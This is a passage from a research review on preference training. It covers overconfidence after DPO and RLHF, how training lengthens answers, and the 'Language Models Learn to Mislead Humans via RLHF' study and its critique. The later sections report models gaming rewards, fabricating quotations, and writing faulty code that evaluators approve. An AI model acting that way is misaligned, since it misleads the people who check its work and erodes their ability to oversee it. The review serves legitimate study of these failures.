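*Forward versus Backward* (2026) found something similar when a model checked its own work. The model flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and 44.7% or 46.3% after, depending on which kind of reasoning the training covered. Accuracy also rose, so part of the drop may be because the remaining errors were harder to spot.

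### Why pretraining should leave a model calibrated

Later papers often cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for both the good calibration of base models and the overconfidence of models trained with RLHF. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory that would explain the difference.

Pretraining penalizes a model according to how little probability it gave to the text that actually followed. If a model is 70% confident in its answers to some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could reduce its penalty by moving some probability away from those answers. This correction is easy enough that long training should make it. Instruction tuning uses the same kind of penalty, so the argument also applies there, at least for questions that resemble the training data. RLHF and DPO optimize different objectives, so the argument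 gives no reason to expect them to produce calibrated models.

The reweighting formula from the previous section shows how preference training could make a model overconfident. Suppose a calibrated starting model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% and one alternative 30%, and the favourite is right 70% of the time. If raters can't check the facts and the favourite gets one extra unit of reward because it sounds more familiar, training at $\beta = 1$ multiplies its odds by 2.72. The model then gives the favourite a probability of 86%, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

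To test the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many of the chat models were overconfident. When base models reasoned step by step through maths problems, they became underconfident.

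The paper's cleanest comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and one trained with DPO after instruction tuning. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

### How much does instruction tuning contribute?

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes a larger share of the added confidence to instruction tuning. The researchers used Tülu 3 8B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The final stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers and human preferences aren't used. Each checkpoint answered 22,267 factual questions, and the researchers counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The last column below is calculated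 from the other two.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Instruction tuning alone quadrupled the number of confident errors, from 63 to 258. DPO then added 363 more, so instruction tuning accounts for about a third of the rise across the two stages. It accounts for just over half of the drop in first-token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible openings. This entropy fell from 3.63 to 2.82 with instruction tuning and to 2.15 with DPO. RLVR added another 231 confident errors.

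Most of the added confidence was in correct answers, as we would hope from a model that has learned which of its answers are likely to be right. The threshold is also less strict than it sounds, because these answers averaged about three tokens, and three tokens at 95% each have a combined probability of only 86%. Even a calibrated model would make some errors above it. But this doesn't explain why the share of errors tripled.

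Answer length distorts the same comparison in another model family. Huang and colleagues found 13 confident errors in an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, compared with 186 in its base model and 655 after DPO. The instruction-tuned model answered in sentences, which lowered its average probability because they contained ordinary words with several natural alternatives. At a lower threshold of 80%, it made 1,473 confident errors and the base model made 1,341. First-token entropy should avoid the length problem, but a model that starts most of its answers with "The" will have low entropy there, however uncertain the rest of the answer is.

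The preprint's headline figure, a 10- to 35-fold increase in confident errors from base to chat models, is less reliable than its comparison between stages. Different parts of the paper report 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for base Llama 3.1 8B on the same number of questions. The paper also reports the base model as more accurate than the chat version in one place and less accurate in another. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the model's weights and a minor part to chat formatting, but their results don't support this for every model. Llama 3 8B Instruct made 637 confident errors with the chat format and 108 without it, against 18 for the base model, so most of its increase disappeared when the formatting was removed.

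### Overconfidence without biased raters

Raters who dislike hedging may cause overconfidence, but it can also arise without them. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, already a chat model, on the same data with each method. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

In the DPO pairs, the preferred answer was the training label, and the rejected answer was a random wrong option or, for maths and trivia questions, an empty string. Neither was chosen for its style, so the objective itself can make a model overconfident. The empty strings may have increased the overconfidence, since rejecting them trains a model to give any answer rather than none.

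*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the output entropy of an instruction-tuned Pythia 2.8B model fell steadily from the start of training against a public reward model. When a model concentrates its probability on fewer outputs, it becomes overconfident unless its accuracy rises to match.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the Qwen3 base models, across model sizes and with all three of its methods for measuring confidence. Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite for Qwen3-8B, whose ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 after post-training. The two studies may have used different questions or prompts, and a base model can also look badly calibrated because it handles a test's format badly. Both comparisons cover all of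 post-training, so neither isolates the effect of the preference stage.

Instruction tuning alone doesn't consistently improve or worsen calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared the first and last rounds of supervised fine-tuning across 216 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure. Calibration got worse in 110 of them, about the number expected by chance, and only two of those declines were statistically significant.

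### Training that restores calibration

Developers can reduce the overconfidence by changing how answers are rewarded. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* proposes two ways to do this with PPO. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on two copies of each answer in a preference pair, one with a high confidence score attached and one with a low score. The model learns to favour the high-confidence copy of answers that raters preferred and the low-confidence copy of answers they rejected.

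The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average:

$$r' = r + 2\,(r - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here $r$ is the score of the bare answer, $\bar{r}$ is the running average, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one unit above average and the model states 90% confidence, it gets a bonus of 0.8. If it scores one unit below average with the same confidence, it loses 0.8. With 20% confidence, the same below-average answer gains 0.6, so the scoring now rewards the model for admitting doubt about a poor answer.

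Both methods gave better calibration than ordinary PPO in the two model families, with similar or better accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, PPO-M reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But both methods train the model to be confident in answers that the reward model would score highly or the raters would approve of, without checking whether those answers are true. Confidence in a wrong answer that people like would still be rewarded.

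Other fixes change DPO itself or correct the model's confidence afterwards. Huang and colleagues capped how far DPO could widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers. After eight passes over the training data, a capped Mistral 7B made 1,559 confident errors and an uncapped one made 2,409, although the two barely differed after one pass. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO models had the worst calibration of the four methods it compared, and that further fine-tuning aimed at calibration gave the lowest ECE. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a pretrained model as a reference to adjust the confidence of a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been through SFT and DPO, which lowered its ECE on medical exam questions from 25.2% to 5.4%.

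When answers can be checked against a reference, reinforcement learning can directly reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *LoVeC* (2025) did this for long answers by giving a higher reward when the stated confidence matched how factual the text was, and calibration improved.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three reinforcement learning methods designed for calibration. ECE improved during training while AUROC fell, so the models' confidence was closer to their accuracy overall but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models had rarely tried different confidence values for the same question, so training had few alternatives to reinforce. Adding a round of supervised fine-tuning for calibration before the reinforcement learning doubled the number of distinct values and improved both measures.

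## Do preference-optimized models write longer justifications?

Preference-optimized models usually write longer answers than the models they started from, sometimes twice as long. It's harder to say whether their justifications get longer, because the studies below measure only the length of whole answers.

### How much length each stage adds

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) comes closest to measuring justifications, because it uses GSM8K maths problems, where most of each answer is the working that leads to a number. On 50 test problems, answers from the base model, Llama 3 8B, averaged 289 characters. Instruction tuning on 1,000 examples raised this to 426, and preference training on another 9,000 raised it to 446. Most of the increase came from instruction tuning, probably because the model was imitating training answers that averaged 457 characters. When the researchers applied DPO directly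 to the base model, its answers grew to 568 characters and often rambled.

The gap can be much larger on open-ended questions. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, gave Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics. The base model averaged 37 words and the chat model 412. Adding a few example answers to the prompt raised the base model's average to 203 words, so a good part of the gap arose because the original prompt didn't show what kind of answer the user wanted. As with hedging, comparing Llama 2's base and chat versions can't show how much of the rest came from RLHF.

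The chat model's extra words weren't all justification, because it more often presented both sides, while the base model mostly picked yes or no. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another chat model, averaged only 98 words on the same questions, so post-training doesn't always produce long answers.

### How much of the reward gain is length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) isolated the preference stage by training instruction-tuned Llama 7B models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD contains conversations with pairs of replies, which a language model wrote under prompts designed to make one better than the other.

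Answers got longer on all three datasets, and their rewards went up. To find out how much of the gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket:

$$\text{gain at equal length} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\bar{r}_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{r}_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$, $n$ is the total, and $\bar{r}_b$ is the bucket's average reward. On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 but the gain at equal length was 0.02, so nearly all the improvement came from a shift towards longer answers.

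| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure is shaky because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already near the length limit, which left little room to gain reward by writing more.

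The last row comes from replacing the reward model with a formula based only on length. The reward was highest at a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, and fell steadily for longer or shorter answers. Language models used in place of human judges rated the resulting answers about as highly as those from ordinary PPO.

The judges' preference for long answers can't fully explain why the model trained on length won 56% of comparisons. Its WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

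In one of their printed examples, the model justifies its answer only after PPO. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate, the starting model answers only "paper cups and plastic cups". After PPO, the model correctly picks iron and aluminum nails, then adds about 150 words of explanation. The explanation includes the nonsensical claim that a magnet can't separate paper cups from plastic cups because they are made of completely different materials.

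### How DPO overshoots its own examples

DPO can make answers longer than both the preferred and the rejected examples it learns from. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, while the trained model's answers were about twice as long.

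The reweighting formula from earlier shows how a four-token difference could have such a large effect. Suppose a starting model has the same chance of stopping after every token, and its answers average 80 tokens. Suppose also that raters slightly prefer longer answers, choosing an answer that is 100 tokens longer 51.6% of the time. This corresponds to a reward of 0.00063 per token and makes preferred answers about four tokens longer than rejected ones, much as in the real data.

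With DPO's β set to 0.1, training multiplies that reward by 10. The chance of continuing after each token rises from 98.75% to about 99.38%, which halves the chance of stopping. The ideal trained model averages about 160 tokens, even though the raters barely cared about length.

Park and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the fact that DPO learns only from stored answers:

1. DPO treats the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the starting model's probabilities as an answer's implicit reward. Training adjusts this reward so that it ranks the stored pairs correctly.
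2. On the stored answers, the implicit reward has little or no correlation with length.
3. The trained model then writes answers much longer than most of those in the dataset. DPO never collects ratings of these new answers, so nobody gets the chance to reject them for being too long.
4. On these new answers, length explains 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward. The model appears to have learned a preference for length that the stored examples didn't reveal.

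The fourth step is weaker evidence than it looks. The trained model gives its own answers more probability, on average, than the starting model does, and the implicit reward adds up this difference token by token. Its longer answers would therefore tend to have higher implicit reward even if DPO had taught it nothing about length. The doubling is better evidence of a length problem.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward. In the notation used here, the ideal model becomes

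$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta (r(x,y) - \alpha |y|)}$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Solving for $r$ and putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the quantity that DPO should now push up for each pair, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\left(|y_w| - |y_l|\right)$$

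The last term models the effect of length on raters' choices. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, length alone predicts that raters will choose it 62% of the time, so the pair has less influence on training. If the preferred answer is shorter, the term is negative and the pair has more influence.

With the penalty, answers were only slightly longer than those of the instruction-tuned model, and GPT-4 rated them about as highly as those of ordinary DPO at the same KL setting. When Park and colleagues compared runs with similar answer lengths, the penalized models had win rates up to about 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

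### Does the training objective favour length?

DPO's scoring might favour long answers even if raters don't. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so if training raises every token's log ratio by 0.01, the total rises by 2 for a 200-token answer and by 0.5 for a 50-token answer. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long preferred answers and underestimates that of short ones. Their alternative, SamPO, compares the same number of randomly chosen tokens from each answer.

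Training on the same preference pairs with both DPO and SamPO separates the effect of the objective from that of the raters. The instruction-tuned Tülu 2 13B averaged 262 tokens before this training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO, so DPO's summing over tokens accounted for 33 of the 110 extra tokens in this run. With Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, SamPO cut the average from 250 tokens to 113. But on summaries of Reddit posts, SamPO's outputs were longer than DPO's (70 tokens against 54), so the choice of objective doesn't always change length in the same direction.

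Lu and colleagues also trained a model on 27,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was always the shorter one. DPO reduced the model's average score on five benchmarks from 49.7 to 40.6, while SamPO left it at 49.7. This is good evidence that DPO works badly when the preferred answers are shorter, but not that it would make a model's answers longer on such data.

It's debatable whether the summing is a flaw. An answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on that. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) supports Lu and colleagues' view with a theoretical argument that DPO is sensitive to length and a modified version of DPO that shortens outputs by 10–40%.

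### Telling the causes apart

Longer answers may also contain more correct information, which would justify raters' preference for them. Lake and colleagues found that one answer from the chat model often covered information that the base model spread over several, and that most of what the chat model left out was unhelpful. They measured coverage, not truth, but GPT-4's average rating for factuality rose from 2.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

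To test whether raters reward length or content, researchers could show them three versions of each answer: the original, a padded version with no new facts, and a version as long as the padded one but with more correct facts. Preferring the padded version to the original would show that raters reward length itself, while preferring the informative version to the padded one would show that they reward content. To test whether the training objective itself lengthens answers, researchers could train a model on pairs labeled by coin flip. These labels would contain no preference to learn, so any consistent lengthening would have to come from the training method.

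Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a model rewrite them to average 477. They then checked how often reward models scored each version above a wrong solution of about 184 words. A reward model with no length bias would do equally well with both versions. An older reward model did no better than chance with the short correct solutions but usually scored the long ones above the wrong solution, so it was rewarding length. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and were more likely to score the wrong solution higher when the correct one was long.

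Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the model's answers then averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and judges preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. The raters' preference for length therefore seems to explain why ordinary PPO lengthened answers on Stack. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation between reward and length (from 0.67 to 0.62), and answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82. Perhaps the better replies contained more content, which the reward model kept rewarding.

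Whether answers get longer or shorter also depends on what raters are asked to reward. When Singhal and colleagues trained with a reward model for harmlessness alone, answers didn't get longer, since a short refusal is often the safest reply. Preference training could also shorten some justifications if it makes a model more agreeable. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 14,375 chatbot responses to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter, perhaps because telling people they are wrong takes more explaining.

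### Reasoning length is a different thing

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users often don't see it. This reasoning can get much longer when reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models trained with a reward for correctness and format became more accurate as their responses grew longer. No rater judged the responses, and the extra steps presumably helped the models work out the answer, so the added length is not evidence that the models learned to be persuasive.

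Rewards for correctness don't always lengthen responses, though. *DeReason* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning began from a base model, high-scoring responses stayed the same length or got longer, while low-scoring ones shrank from about 1,200 tokens to below 500. When it began from an instruction-tuned model, responses of all kinds mostly got shorter.

Wrong answers can also get longer without any pressure to persuade. *R²PO* (2026) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same question. After 100 training steps, wrong answers to GSM8K problems had grown from 281 tokens to 295, while right answers stayed at 212. The paper attributes this growth to the penalty for a wrong answer being spread over more tokens when the answer is longer. The test covered only 100 problems, so the difference could be noise. A reader who saw only the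 longer wrong answers might well mistake them for attempts to persuade.

Reasoning and justification are hard to separate in maths, where the working both produces the answer and justifies it. The increase in *Balancing the Budget* could therefore reflect more careful reasoning, more thorough explanation, or both. Telling every model which conclusion to defend, as suggested earlier, would leave only the justification to measure.

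### Length control and recent models

Much of the evidence for large increases in length comes from models and datasets from 2023 and 2024. Since then, developers have tried to remove the preference for longer responses from evaluation and training, and the effect appears to have weakened.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes two ways to control for length in AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judge compares answers. One fits a regression to the judge's choices and removes the part due to length. The other, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of matching length. In Lu and colleagues' results, DPO more than doubled Tülu 2's ordinary win rate, from 5.1% to 10.7%, but raised its length-controlled win rate by only half, from 10.0% to 15.0%. Some of the improvement therefore wasn't due to length.

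Controlling for length can also discount useful content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides a judge's preference into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does. Longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, so correcting for length may remove credit they deserve. It may also remove undeserved credit for confident but false claims, because information mass doesn't measure truth.

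Newer training data seem less biased toward longer answers. In a preference dataset described in *PIKA* (2025), the answers a reward model chose were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The longest of five candidates won 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A small bias can still matter, as the DPO example above showed. Some developers also control length during training. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano got a bonus for conciseness, but only for answers that were good enough.

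The effect on length also depends on the starting model. When Lu and colleagues applied DPO to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained with RLHF and DPO, the average answer went from 421 to 422 tokens. Meta's training may already have captured most of the benefit of longer answers. None of this work compares a current commercial chatbot before and after its preference stage, so it is unclear how much that stage still lengthens answers.

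Corrections for length bias can also seem more effective than they are. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval. That correlation pooled answers to different prompts, but preference training compares answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, after the correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and all five reward models favoured longer ones on GSM8K.

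## Does preference training make wrong answers more convincing to people?

A long, confident answer may still not convince people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested persuasion more directly by having people judge answers from models before and after RLHF. People accepted many more of the wrong answers after RLHF. In the reading half of the study, however, the training reward did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which limits how far the result applies to ordinary preference training.

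### Being right and looking right

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether people with limited time approve of it, and the score used in training. The training score is an automatic substitute for people's approval, because RLHF needs far more scores than people can supply.

If the training reward misses the same errors that people miss, a model that learns to exploit this will also convince people of wrong answers. But a model can earn a high reward with bad answers without fooling people. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier summarization model that did well on an automatic measure by writing barely readable summaries, which any reader could reject.

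In earlier experiments on models that mislead, researchers mostly induced the behaviour on purpose, for example by instructing the model to deceive. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether it would also appear "under a standard RLHF pipeline", where nobody asks for it.

### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. If the model was wrong both before and after training, it defended the same wrong option both times. Apart from chance, any change in how many people accepted that option must then come from the argument.

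The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Before RLHF, the researchers fine-tuned a model for each task: Llama 2 7B on 531 example answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a model for writing code, on 2,148 correct programs. They then trained these fine-tuned models with PPO, so the study can't show how persuasive the base models were.

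For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' replies. Of the study's rewards, this one is closest to what a developer would use to train a chatbot.

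For programming, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests. This reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. The reward is therefore a good approximation of hurried human judgment, but the training used no human preferences.

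The evaluators for the reading task were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. For programming, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. No evaluator knew which version of a model had produced an answer or saw the same question twice. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

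The researchers hired 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, especially readers who agreed blindly with the model. The evaluators who remained were probably harder to fool than average. But the readers had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage that takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so they had to skim for the relevant lines or trust the argument.

### Which wrong answers people accepted

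Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely improved. The false positive rates below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, which keeps question difficulty the same.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
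| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

We can estimate which answers received the extra approvals by comparing the changes in approval and error rate. Accepting one more wrong answer raises both by the same amount, while accepting one more right answer raises approval and lowers the error rate. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so if correctness stayed exactly the same, practically all the extra approvals went to faulty programs. By the same calculation, the task-specific reading reward added 10.8 points of approval for wrong answers and removed 4.8 for right ones. The loss for right answers could be noise, but these results show no sign that RLHF made good arguments easier to recognize.

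The false positive rates are based on about 100 wrong answers from each version, so each rise has a margin of error of around 13 points. Wen and colleagues also compared each evaluator's error rate on the two versions. It rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. All three increases were statistically significant, although the programming result, from ten evaluators, was only just significant (p = 0.049). An effect is therefore very likely, but its size is uncertain.

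Evaluators didn't become careless either. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Evaluators stated how sure they were, and they endorsed wrong reading answers with 100% confidence more often after RLHF. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in endorsements at 75%. The programming figures are hard to interpret because evaluators earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $1 for a wrong verdict with full confidence, and $2 for "unsure". An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty and only $2 from admitting doubt. The researchers warn against treating these confidence levels as probabilities.

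### How the answers changed

On one reading question about redirecting funds towards open-access journals, the model wrongly answered, both before and after RLHF, that publishers would end up with more money. Before RLHF, it argued that publishers could reinvest their subscription income, which open access would take away. After RLHF, it offered what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. An evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated, but even genuine figures about national economies wouldn't show that publishers get richer.

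The starting model also made up evidence, but evaluators sometimes found that evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. In other cases, the model switched from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, it defended one option throughout, and its logical errors were harder to spot.

Some of the added persuasiveness therefore came from basic coherence. A small model fine-tuned on 531 examples argues badly, so almost any improvement in its writing would help it convince people. Current chatbots rarely lose track of which option they are defending, so preference training may add less to their persuasiveness. The study didn't include a control checkpoint with extra instruction tuning, which would have shown how much of the improvement needed a preference reward.

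For programs, the false positive rate rose after RLHF, but this had little to do with rhetoric. The programs came without any argument, and evaluators accepted incorrect ones because the errors were hard to find. After RLHF, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. But it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the starting model's program failed the first one.

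The researchers also tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but this one did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. The model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong. RLHF can select for errors that people miss even if the model doesn't represent them as errors, so the word "mislead" in the paper's title needn't imply anything like lying.

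### Rewarding true correctness

PPO might make answers more convincing whatever the reward, in which case the rise in false positives would not be evidence about human judgment. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained control models on true correctness. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every APPS test. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

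Correctness improved on both tasks, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the original rewards, so PPO alone doesn't explain the main result, and the choice of reward matters a great deal.

The reading control succeeded partly because evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as not accepting the answer. This lowers the false positive rate even when the evaluator hasn't noticed a mistake. Evaluators were often unsure because the control's reward didn't depend on the argument, so its arguments were generally unconvincing. In programming, by contrast, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

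Rewarding a model only for correct answers removes the pressure to persuade people, but it also removes the pressure to explain, which can make maths solutions harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family to get grade-school maths problems right, with no reward for clear working. The models became accurate, but people with limited time found their solutions harder to evaluate.

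### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) re-ran the original paper's reading experiment with its released code and the general reward, but didn't repeat the human evaluation. As in the original, the training reward rose and accuracy fell somewhat. But their trained models chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The released starting model already favored B, choosing it for 88.5% of questions.

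One possible explanation is that the code cut the stories during PPO to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories, and it judged that the shortened one lacked enough information to settle the question in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

A model that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would score only about 56%, though clues in the wording of the options might add a little. Wen and colleagues' control, which rewarded true correctness, did improve, so there was something to learn even if it used the same shortened stories. But the room for improvement was small, so RLHF's failure to raise accuracy on this task is not very informative.

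The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options, and the language model's answer and argument, but none of the story. It couldn't check whether a quotation was real, so an invented one could score as high as a genuine one. Training could still reward an argument for being fluent and specific, or for sounding like arguments that people had accepted before.

Chandna and colleagues call both problems major bugs and say the paper doesn't mention them. The second claim is only partly fair, because an appendix table in the paper lists the reward models' inputs and the story isn't among them. But the main text doesn't discuss the omission, and readers couldn't have known from the paper that the code shortened the stories.

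These problems make the reading experiment a purer test of persuasion. The model usually lacked the information to pick the right option, and the reward model couldn't identify that option either, so PPO had little to improve except the argument. The rise in the false positive rate shows that the trained model became better at defending wrong answers, even to people who had the story. It doesn't show that the same would happen when training can also make the answers more accurate.

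The critique weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A more basic limitation is that the reward was based on two easy tests, so the result is more about weak checking in general than about human preferences.

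### What happened with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version of the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave both the language model and the reward model the whole story. Llama 2 can handle only 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model reason before choosing an option, whereas in the original experiment it chose first and argued afterwards. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions, telling it to trust only quotations that matched the story word for word.

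Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. When the reward model can check an answer against its source, getting the answer right may be the easiest way to earn a higher reward.

To separate the effect of the stories from the other changes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the full stories. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement depended on having the story. But the reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while the reward rose, disappeared. This contradicts their claim that missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original, because the information was still missing in this run. The new model or the new instructions must have contributed, and no run tested these separately. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics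 processors, and the group had a tight academic budget.

More importantly, this definition of reward hacking doesn't measure persuasion. If a model's accuracy stayed at 50% while its arguments became much more convincing, people would accept more of its wrong answers, but this wouldn't count as reward hacking. Wen and colleagues reported almost exactly this pattern.

Nobody showed human evaluators the wrong answers from the corrected run either. These still made up 28% of the model's answers after training, and we don't know whether they were more or less convincing than the starting model's errors. In the earlier example with separate rewards for being right and for sounding sure, training made wrong answers rarer but more assertive. A reward model that checks quotations might prevent this by penalizing invented evidence, but testing that would require a human study.

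The corrected run covers one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reading reward to have the same problems, since it was also computed without the story, but they didn't rerun it. They ran only small checks on the programming task.

### The original authors' reply

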